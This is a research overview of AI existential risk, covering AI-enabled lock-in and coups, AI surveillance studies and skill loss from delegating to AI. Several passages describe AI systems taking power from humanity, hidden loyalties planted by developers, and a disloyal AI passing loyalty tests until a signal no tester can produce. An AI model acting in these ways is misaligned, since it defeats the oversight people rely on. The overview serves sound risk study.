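Convergence Analysis recommends reserving "existential catastrophe" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes". Later writers often shorten this to "trajectory change", though Beckstead's use of that term included existential catastrophes as an extreme case. The narrower meaning is convenient, but it still depends on how much potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential, which is disputed.

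### Is disempowerment always a catastrophe?

The disagreements so far have been about how much value is lost, but with AI it may also be unclear whether any value is lost. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI systems might take power from humanity. Its final premise is that if nearly all humans permanently and unintentionally lost their power, this would be an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also treats this as a separate premise, and notes that some philosophers would reject it even for a future without humanity, for instance because they think creating happy people doesn't make the world better.

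Carlsmith thinks someone optimistic about what the AI systems would do with their power can question the premise. He is unconvinced that all sufficiently intelligent systems would come to share similar goals because those goals are right. If somebody programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to try to win, or to reduce poverty. He finds it harder to assess whether advanced systems would cooperate with people for strategic reasons, but thinks it unwise to rely on such reasons when the systems would be much more powerful than humans. He also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the possibility that the systems might be conscious and happy, or share some human values.

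Carlsmith is also concerned about how the change comes about. Sharing power with AI systems may be the right course in the end, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and they may have just claims to political rights. But he wants humanity to choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them. Definitions based on value reflect this concern only indirectly. If AI systems took power without anyone's consent and then created a wonderful future, Greaves's formula would probably not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, provided the evidence beforehand had pointed to that future. Someone who thinks people are entitled to make that choice themselves could still regard the takeover as a terrible wrong.

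Carlsmith also explains why he doesn't settle on an exact definition. A very good future is "open" to an all-powerful AI only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him. If the definition uses expected value instead, bad news could count as an existential catastrophe, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought. Greaves's imaging seems to avoid this second problem, because learning the size of the universe doesn't make it smaller.

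### Sudden and gradual routes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that gradual changes can also lead to an existential catastrophe, which people often picture as a single dramatic event. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

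Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. AI has automated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as authoritarian states. Attackers use household devices to target power grids. Society might survive any of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but can together change the climate irreversibly.

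The story shows how the parts could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. The two hypotheses differ in how the catastrophe arrives. Both end in an existential catastrophe, so a gradual loss doesn't belong among the smaller trajectory changes just because it is gradual. It is also hard to say when a gradual catastrophe happens, because Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return rather than the eventual collapse.

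### Can people regain their influence?

Kasirzadeh's gradual route still ends in a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures could spread, distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. The third might involve no collapse, and people might be numerous, healthy and prosperous.

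To account for this, they split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

*P*(existential) = *P*(catastrophe) × *P*(no adequate recovery, given a catastrophe) + *P*(existential without a catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster, and an adequate recovery has to preserve or restore people's influence as well as their lives and institutions. The formula's last term includes gradual disempowerment, which anyone who studies only disasters and recovery from them will miss. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula.

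Their test for permanent disempowerment has two conditions. The first is that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. To have that influence, they needn't supervise every AI system, but they must be able in practice to challenge important decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. A legal right to do so isn't enough, because an organisation may have the right to switch off a system but be unable to manage without it. The second condition is that people have no realistic way to regain that influence. If they do have one, the loss isn't permanent, however little influence they have now.

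Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Under the treaty, three generations of votes that changed nothing would be weak evidence of permanence. Finding that the enforcement systems control every army and will accept no amendment would be much stronger evidence, because it would explain why later attempts should fail too.

The test helps show whether a loss is permanent, but not how bad it is. Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is existential only if it severely curtails humanity's potential, and that deciding whether it does involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter. People who value self-government for its own sake will probably judge disempowerment existential sooner than people who care only about how well lives go.

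### Eight outcomes compared

The table sorts eight possible outcomes by whether people could undo them and how much of the future's value each would remove. "Disputed" marks outcomes that count as existential catastrophes under some definitions but not others.

| Outcome | Could people undo it? | Value lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills a billion people and civilisation recovers fully | Yes, except for the deaths | Immense for the victims, small beside the whole future | No |
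| AI helps to eliminate all disease for good | No | None; the future improves | No |
| The owners of the star systems never amend the treaty, at a cost of 5% | Only the owners could, and they never will | Small | No |
| Half the universe goes permanently to a civilisation that does nothing good with it | No | About half | Disputed. It depends on the threshold |
| A world dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown | Almost certainly not | Nearly all | Disputed. Yes on expected value; no if potential means the best future still possible |
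| Technology stops for ever at about today's level | No | Most of what humanity could have achieved | Disputed. Yes for Bostrom; on expected value, only if people could otherwise have expected a much better future |
| AI systems take power without consent and keep people comfortable | No | Anywhere from none to nearly all | Disputed. It depends on what the systems do, and on whether self-government matters for its own sake |
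| Humanity dies out this century | No | All | Yes, although some theories of value deny that this would be very bad |

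## Could AI keep rulers, laws or values in place indefinitely?

No dictatorship has ever had a 99% chance of lasting for ever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish conquistadors and their local allies after about a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make far more durable institutions possible. People could use it to build an institution that competently pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would need to agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

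The argument requires only AGI that costs no more than human labour, not superintelligence. It applies whatever the institution is for, whether its founders want to keep all decisions democratic, ban weapons of mass destruction, or make everyone revere a particular religion.

### Storing values in minds

The people who wrote the Bible influence people today far more than anyone who lived before writing. But nobody can ask them about a moral problem that a new technology has raised, and they didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have said. An institution with AGI could preserve a mind as well as a text, perhaps as a detailed simulation of a founder's brain, or as an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders and learning what they meant.

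Suppose two owners of star systems disagree about a planet that has drifted from one system into the other. Their treaty has no rule for drifting planets because nobody thought of them. A human court would have to guess what the signatories intended. The enforcement systems could instead start up an AI that the signatories trained in the year they signed, explain the problem, and ask it what they intended. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

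### Protecting the copies from errors

A stored mind is a long string of digits, and hardware faults sometimes change them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and, where they differ, use the digit that most of them share.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, whatever happens to the others, and the institution compares the copies once a year and repairs any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupt. The chance of that is

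3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be corrupt, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. Five copies would still fail about ten times in a million years, but eleven would have only about a 0.04% chance of failing even once in that time. Fifteen would have about a 0.06% chance of failing in a billion years.

Engineers have more efficient codes than plain copying, and a similar method protects calculations. The institution breaks a calculation into parts, runs each part on several machines, and passes on the most common answer. The redundancy needed per step grows slowly with the length of the calculation. In the basic version, a trillion-step calculation needs only about twice as much per step as a million-step one.

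The weak assumption here is that copies fail independently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is fair for small hardware faults but not for larger events, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all the data in it at once. They therefore propose keeping copies in many places, so that only a worldwide event could destroy them all. Natural events on that scale are rare. A large asteroid threatens people mainly because the dust would block sunlight and kill crops, and AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored fuel could keep running until it settled.

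Shared flaws and deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that something corrupts every copy in the same way, perhaps a mistake in software they all use. However many copies the institution keeps, its risk can't fall below 0.1% a year, so it will last about a thousand years on average. For a 99% chance of surviving a million years, it would have to cut the shared risk to about one in a hundred million a year.

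### Delegating enforcement

Rulers have always had to rely on people who also want other things, such as safety, status or sex. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could eventually build AI systems that pursue a goal more single-mindedly than any human official. The builders could test each system in thousands of simulated emergencies, and might be able to read its intentions from its internal computations.

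MacAskill describes how a hegemon might use AGI to preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then either let that AGI run the country or design every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, but each would have to verify that the other's armed systems were loyal to the treaty. This verification would depend on future advances in working out an AI's goals from its neural network.

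All this requires alignment, which nobody has solved in general. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough. A dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying a system before using it. The system's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. A group might prefer an AI that mostly shared its values to a long line of descendants who each passed on a slightly different version.

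But only an institution that already dominates has all these advantages. A group still racing its rivals can't spend years studying one system, and it may have to use systems too capable to understand. If those systems have goals of their own, the group won't get the institution it wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned AI would then probably rule the world, which most people would call an existential catastrophe.

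### Checking for drift

An AI's goals could change even if error correction keeps its stored data intact and its program running correctly. The systems that enforce the treaty have to learn about new weapons, colonies and legal arguments. If an AI's goals are mixed up with the rest of what it knows, as they seem to be in people, learning might sometimes cause value drift, a gradual and unintended change in its goals. The meanings of words can also shift. The treaty divides the star systems according to wealth, and an AI's idea of wealth might change as the economy does.

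One remedy is to reset AI systems often. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI and tell them only what they need to know. The copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions to see whether the order mattered. Some jobs take too long for frequent resets. An AI engineer, for instance, may need years of experience, but fresher copies could supervise it and approve each new design.

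The institution could also test its systems' loyalty, but a disloyal AI might behave well until it saw a signal that no tester could produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest putting systems under supervision whenever such a signal appears, or inspecting their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Votes among copies of an AI can correct random drift, but, as with the stored data, this works only if errors are independent. Suppose a hundred copies consider a new argument that the shares in the treaty should follow population instead of wealth. If a fault leads one copy to accept the argument, the other 99 will outvote it. But if the design they share makes the argument persuasive to them, all hundred may accept it.

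The institution could try to catch shared drift by giving an older copy a summary of the newer copies' reasoning and seeing whether it objected. But the older copy might object only because it had learned less, and its veto would then preserve a mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that what counts as drift depends on the goal. An institution that feared drift above all could refuse to let its systems consider troublesome questions, or even stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. An incoherent set of values could then survive because nobody was allowed to examine it. But if technology stopped too early, the institution might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable.

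Some of these methods might also be wrong in themselves. If the systems are digital minds with interests, repeatedly resetting and testing them could do great harm. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set this question aside, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do.

### Suppressing rivals

An institution that dominates the world and has enough loyal AI doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Workers can bring down a government by going on strike, but not if AI systems grow the food, run the power stations and command the army. Anyone who wanted to overthrow the institution would have to attack it.

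In the extreme case, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person at all times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain. If an AI of human ability could run on that much, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, far more than most people earn. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the cost to between about $300 and $15,000 a year, and AI might also make the world much richer.

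Much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons or armies that could threaten it, and from settling in space it didn't control. It would have little reason to suppress opinions, because its enforcers wouldn't change sides however unpopular it became. So people can openly call the shares in the treaty unfair without putting it at risk. An institution that can prevent revolutions could also let people change its laws by voting, if its founders wanted that.

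Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack. Meeting a stronger alien civilisation could also threaten the institution, but the three researchers expect any such meeting to be billions of years away.

### What ended earlier regimes?

The table lists the causes of instability that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss. They don't claim that the list is complete.

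| Cause | Example | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's defeat in the Second World War ended Hitler's regime | Not by itself. One power would have to dominate the world, or defence would have to be much easier than attack |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | Yes for AI rulers; for human rulers, only if medicine could stop ageing |
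| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Largely, once society had invented everything important or one group was too strong for an invention to unseat it |
| Rebellion by a regime's own supporters | An army stages a coup or refuses to stop one | Yes, if aligned AI replaced the supporters |
| Rebellion by everyone else | A popular revolution | Only if the regime was far stronger than the population |

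People disagree about how much ageing matters. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg estimates that without ageing, the average dictator, who rules for about 12 years, would gain only about four more. He used databases of political leaders to model how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power, then removed the effect of ageing. The risk of losing power is high at first, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and slowly rises again. Few dictators die naturally, and most lose power to ambitious people around them.

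The economist Bryan Caplan thinks an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. He also considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, found that a dictator's death in office usually leaves the regime in place. Both can be true, because a regime can outlive its ruler and still change its policies. When that essay appeared, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old. Dictators are getting older. According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55.

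Sandberg's estimate is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, it is an average, and the main concern here is the rare ruler who would last for centuries. If one dictator in fifty gained 200 years and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be only four years. Second, his data come from dictators who depended on other people. If loyal AI replaced the generals and secret policemen who usually overthrow a dictator, ageing would become one of the main remaining threats, and removing it could add far more than four years.

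### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But such a government might not be stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. Each Stalin might want to be the one in charge. A ruler who wanted loyal officials would probably do better with AI designed for the job.

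Rulers could also preserve their values by designing the next generation to support them, and if they were certain of that support, they wouldn't need surveillance. MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks it is much more likely that the subjects of a future dictatorship would support it, because they were designed to, than that most would secretly hate it, as people usually imagine.

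The same technology could lock in a society's values even without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better views. If moral progress works similarly, parents who made sure their children shared their morals could end that progress without meaning to.

People may also become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. MacAskill's examples include a religious believer who makes himself incapable of doubt and a party member who makes her allegiance permanent to prove her loyalty. Ordinary people might face pressure to make similar changes, such as giving themselves an unshakeable hatred of views their community condemns. Some choices would remove any wish to reverse them, such as choosing to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying him. Such choices would matter most if the people who made them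 also held power for a very long time.

### How a small group could take control

Most of these methods work best for a group that already dominates. A group might come to dominate by agreement, as with the treaty, or by force. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy.

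In the past, anyone who planned a coup needed soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside, and any of them might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could weaken this protection. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. AI developers could give their systems loyalties that stay hidden until other institutions depend on those systems. A few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

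Companies and governments can guard against these causes. Companies can forbid their systems to help anyone seize power illegally, and can have auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. They can also share access to their best systems, so that no small group has abilities that everyone else lacks. Governments can set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain should be spread across democratic countries. Companies and governments need to adopt these safeguards early, because a group that already controlled the army's AI would have no reason to accept them.

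A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time.

A successful coup in one country would not by itself make anything permanent. The country would have to become dominant, or at least hold its territory indefinitely. Even then, the new ruler might later give up power, though MacAskill thinks this is less likely under a dictator than under most other governments. People who seek that much power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

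### Evidence from AI surveillance

Some governments already use AI for political control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. They used a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies to identify AI purchases, including those made by police and other security agencies.

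When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), security agencies' purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both increases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that they could attribute to the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people protest, but have no obvious direct effect on whether police buy facial recognition. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

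It is harder to tell whether the technology works, since the police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually leads to unrest, and found that it had a smaller effect where security agencies had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police, and more of their new staff took skilled desk jobs. This is a modest example of AI replacing the people a regime depends on.

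The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, but they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. They note that the cycle could end, for instance if companies stopped innovating because they feared the state would seize their property.

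The study is good evidence that AI can help an autocratic government contain local unrest. It is much weaker evidence about whether the government will last, because its data cover only a few years and dictators don't usually lose power through local protests.

Democracies use similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, from conception to current use, in the United States (number-plate cameras), Britain (facial-recognition vans), the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. For example, police could use data that other agencies had collected for ordinary administration, and staff ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge.

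Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight because they answered to the executive, especially its security and military agencies. When several organisations shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted a definition of surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English, so the six cases can't show how common these problems are. But they show that a democratic government may already have some of the tools a later, less democratic one would want.

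### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could make a regime permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He says such a government has reached "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to leave Earth for good.

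Whether rulers, laws or values stay in place forever depends on how the risk of failure changes from one term to the next. If every term carries a 10% chance of failure, whatever its length, they are virtually certain to fail eventually. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves with each new term, there is about an 81% chance that they never fail.

| Terms completed | Total years in power | Regimes surviving at a constant 10% | Regimes surviving if the chance halves |
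|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 17% | 81% |

If regimes have a constant 10% chance of falling each term, all of them fall eventually, but about one in six lasts more than a million years. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each term, about 81% never fall. Nearly all the risk to these regimes comes in the first few terms, so anyone who wanted to stop one would have to act early.

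These results depend on the terms getting longer. If every term lasted ten years and carried a 10% chance of failure, 35% of regimes would survive for a century, and practically none for 10,230 years. A 10% risk is also low for the first ten years. With Sandberg's average of about 12 years and a constant risk, an ordinary dictator would be more likely than not to fall in that time. A shared risk that the regime couldn't remove would also matter more as the terms lengthened. Even a 0.01% chance of collapse each year from such a risk would by itself end 64% of regimes within 10,230 years and almost all of them within 100,000.

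MacAskill nevertheless thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI could arrive while today's leaders are still in power. The framers of the US Constitution may even have done so unknowingly. Their liberal values have survived, with changes, for about 250 years, and might last far longer if the United States led the transition to superintelligence and built them into AI-enforced institutions.

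Leaders could also start the process without intending to make anything permanent. If AI caused decades of change in a few years, they might want stronger surveillance to survive those years or to stop terrorists from making new weapons. Many of the tools for staying in power would then already exist, and extending their use might be easy.

### How strong is the argument?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the parts of their argument about preserving information and defeating rivals solid. They are less certain that people could align AI with an institution's values and keep it aligned. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a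 society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they think the case is strong enough that readers should give this a probability of at least 20%.

Even if such a society is possible, as these judgements consider, people might never build one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change, and that most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought. In that case, institutions that kept reconsidering their values would end up with similar ones whatever their founders wanted, and only institutions that refused to do so could preserve different values.

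One argument for expecting lock-in eventually is that a society has many chances to enter a stable state but would rarely leave one. If the chance of entering were 0.1% a year and nobody ever left, 63% of societies would be in such a state after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. The argument assumes that the state is permanent, which is the point in dispute, and it doesn't show that lock-in will happen soon.

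MacAskill thinks early lock-in is fairly likely, because people with power have often tried to keep it and to destroy rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's possible value, meaning how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

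## Could people lose skills and influence that they cannot regain?

A change can also become permanent without anyone trying to preserve it. Suppose an opposition movement finds a way to shut down the AI systems that enforce the star-system treaty. Those systems also run the hospitals, the power grid and the food supply, and no living person has ever done those jobs. The movement could end the treaty only by risking a famine, so it leaves the systems running.

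People already depend on electricity in much the same way, but plenty of engineers know how to build a power station. If people hand the engineering to AI as well, they could lose the knowledge they would need to manage without AI.

### A model of lost skill

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use two equations to work out when such dependence becomes hard to undo. One variable, *H*, is people's skill at some kind of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). The other, *D*, is the share of that work they delegate to AI. A constant, *K*, measures the AI's ability on the same scale as *H*.

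Skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The term before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − *D*, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. Because of the small number ε, people with no skill can still learn a little, for instance through formal training. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting.

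Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*].

People delegate more if the AI is better than they are, and also if others are delegating. Park and colleagues give these two pressures equal weight, so delegation falls only if people's skill exceeds the AI's by more than *D*, the share of work they delegate. Suppose the AI's ability is 0.85 and people delegate 10% of the work. Delegation will fall if their skill is above 0.95. But if they delegate more than 15%, even perfect skill, which is 1, isn't enough, and delegation can only grow. If the AI's ability is 0.95, delegation can only grow once it exceeds 5%.

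Skill can fall suddenly. While people delegate little to AI, practice keeps them skilled, and skilled people have less reason to delegate. Once they delegate too much, they practise less and get worse, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more. A small improvement in the AI can move a group from the first situation to the second. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predator populations.

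Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each level of AI ability.

| AI's ability (*K*) | People's average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill fell most steeply when the AI's ability was about 0.85. This threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions about learning, forgetting and social pressure.

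Superintelligence would be far above the threshold. If *K* is greater than 1, the equations have no stable state in which people keep their skill, and any group that delegates even a little will eventually delegate everything. But this result assumes that people hand over whatever AI does better. People still learn chess, even though computers have beaten the best players for decades.

### How long would recovery take?

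With the simulation's values, people who delegate everything lose half their skill in about 23 time steps. If they lose access to the AI after their skill has fallen to zero, they learn very slowly at first because they have almost nothing to build on. They need about 50 steps to regain the first tenth of their skill and about 92 to regain half. In the model, regaining the first half therefore takes about four times as long as losing the first half.

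That is far from irreversible. Park and colleagues write that people would need about 2,000 steps to regain half their skill, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Neither figure follows from their equation. Elsewhere they give a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which is about what the equation implies if skill starts from 0.01 instead of zero. Even if ε were one in a million, regaining half would take fewer than 300 steps. If each step is a month, 92 steps is less than eight years.

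In the model, the bigger obstacle is that people won't stop delegating. They have no reason to practise while the AI is available and better than they are, so somebody has to withdraw it or restrict its use. The opposition movement could perhaps have retrained people to run the power grid within a few years, but it had to keep the grid running in the meantime.

Park and colleagues recommend restricting AI before people lose skill. With the AI's ability at 0.90, they find that making people do 20% of their work without it raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still lose more than two-thirds of their skill. To keep more than half, people have to do 40% of the work themselves. Unreliable AI has a similar effect, because people have to practise when it fails. If it is unavailable a quarter of the time, final skill rises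 from 0.127 to 0.346.

People might also use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model. Moving all the spare time to the second skill slightly raised total ability, but only while AI was bad at that skill, and people lost both skills once AI was good at both.

### What the model's data can support

The threshold and the slow recovery follow from the equations, and nobody has observed either, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They think current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay, but they call the threshold a hypothesis.

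Even the estimates are rough. To find the rate of forgetting, Park and colleagues took a reported loss of skill in each of four fields (education, medicine, navigation and aviation) and calculated

β = −ln(1 − loss) / time.

A 21% loss over 12 weeks, for example, gives about 0.02 a week. The formula produces a value for any loss, so fitting it to one measurement doesn't test the model. The aviation figure is also questionable because it treats a failure rate as a loss of skill. In one experiment, 38% of pilots failed a test of whether they knew what was going on around them, and Park and colleagues count this as a 38% loss.

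Park and colleagues also fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of school students, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but nearly all these scores date from before students had capable AI, and curricula and much else changed over the same period. They accept that the comparison can't show what caused the scores to fall.

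A better test may already be under way. Park and colleagues estimate AI's ability by dividing its scores on four knowledge and professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the model's threshold for collapse applied directly to these scores, skill should have been collapsing for some time in any profession that uses these systems heavily. But test scores probably overstate what AI can do in a real job, so the absence of a collapse wouldn't refute the model.

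### Have people lost skills to AI?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland, counting only the colonoscopies they did without AI. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the months after AI became routine, they found one in 22.4%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) puts the total at 1,443 procedures and treats the result as a signal for others to test, because something else might have changed between the two periods.

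According to *Brainrot* (2026), an overview of research on AI and skill loss, chance determined which colonoscopies used AI. That prevents doctors from choosing AI for the hardest cases, but it doesn't make the earlier patients comparable to the later ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at their job.

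A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
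|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after AI use. Of all 13 doctors, six found polyps less often afterward than before, five more often, and two about as often.

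In the trial, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about 7% lower after using AI than before (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). The fall in Poland corresponds to a drop of about 27% in the odds, just outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been temporary. Those doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may instead never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Researchers could settle the question only by taking AI away from doctors whose skills had clearly declined and seeing whether they recovered.

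### Skills that people never learn

Students who use AI from the start may never learn a skill, unlike experienced doctors, who learned theirs before they stopped practising. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four practice sessions scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had access. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse than those who had never had access.

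Laboratory studies also suggest that the way people use AI affects their later skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles as they first gained and then lost access to a simulated AI assistant. They asked for more help when help was cheap. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone, but their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had still done themselves than on how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI chatbots and recommends designs that help people notice when they are giving up practice they will need later.

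Training with AI may even help doctors build skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards. With so few doctors, the result could easily be due to differences between the doctors themselves rather than their training.

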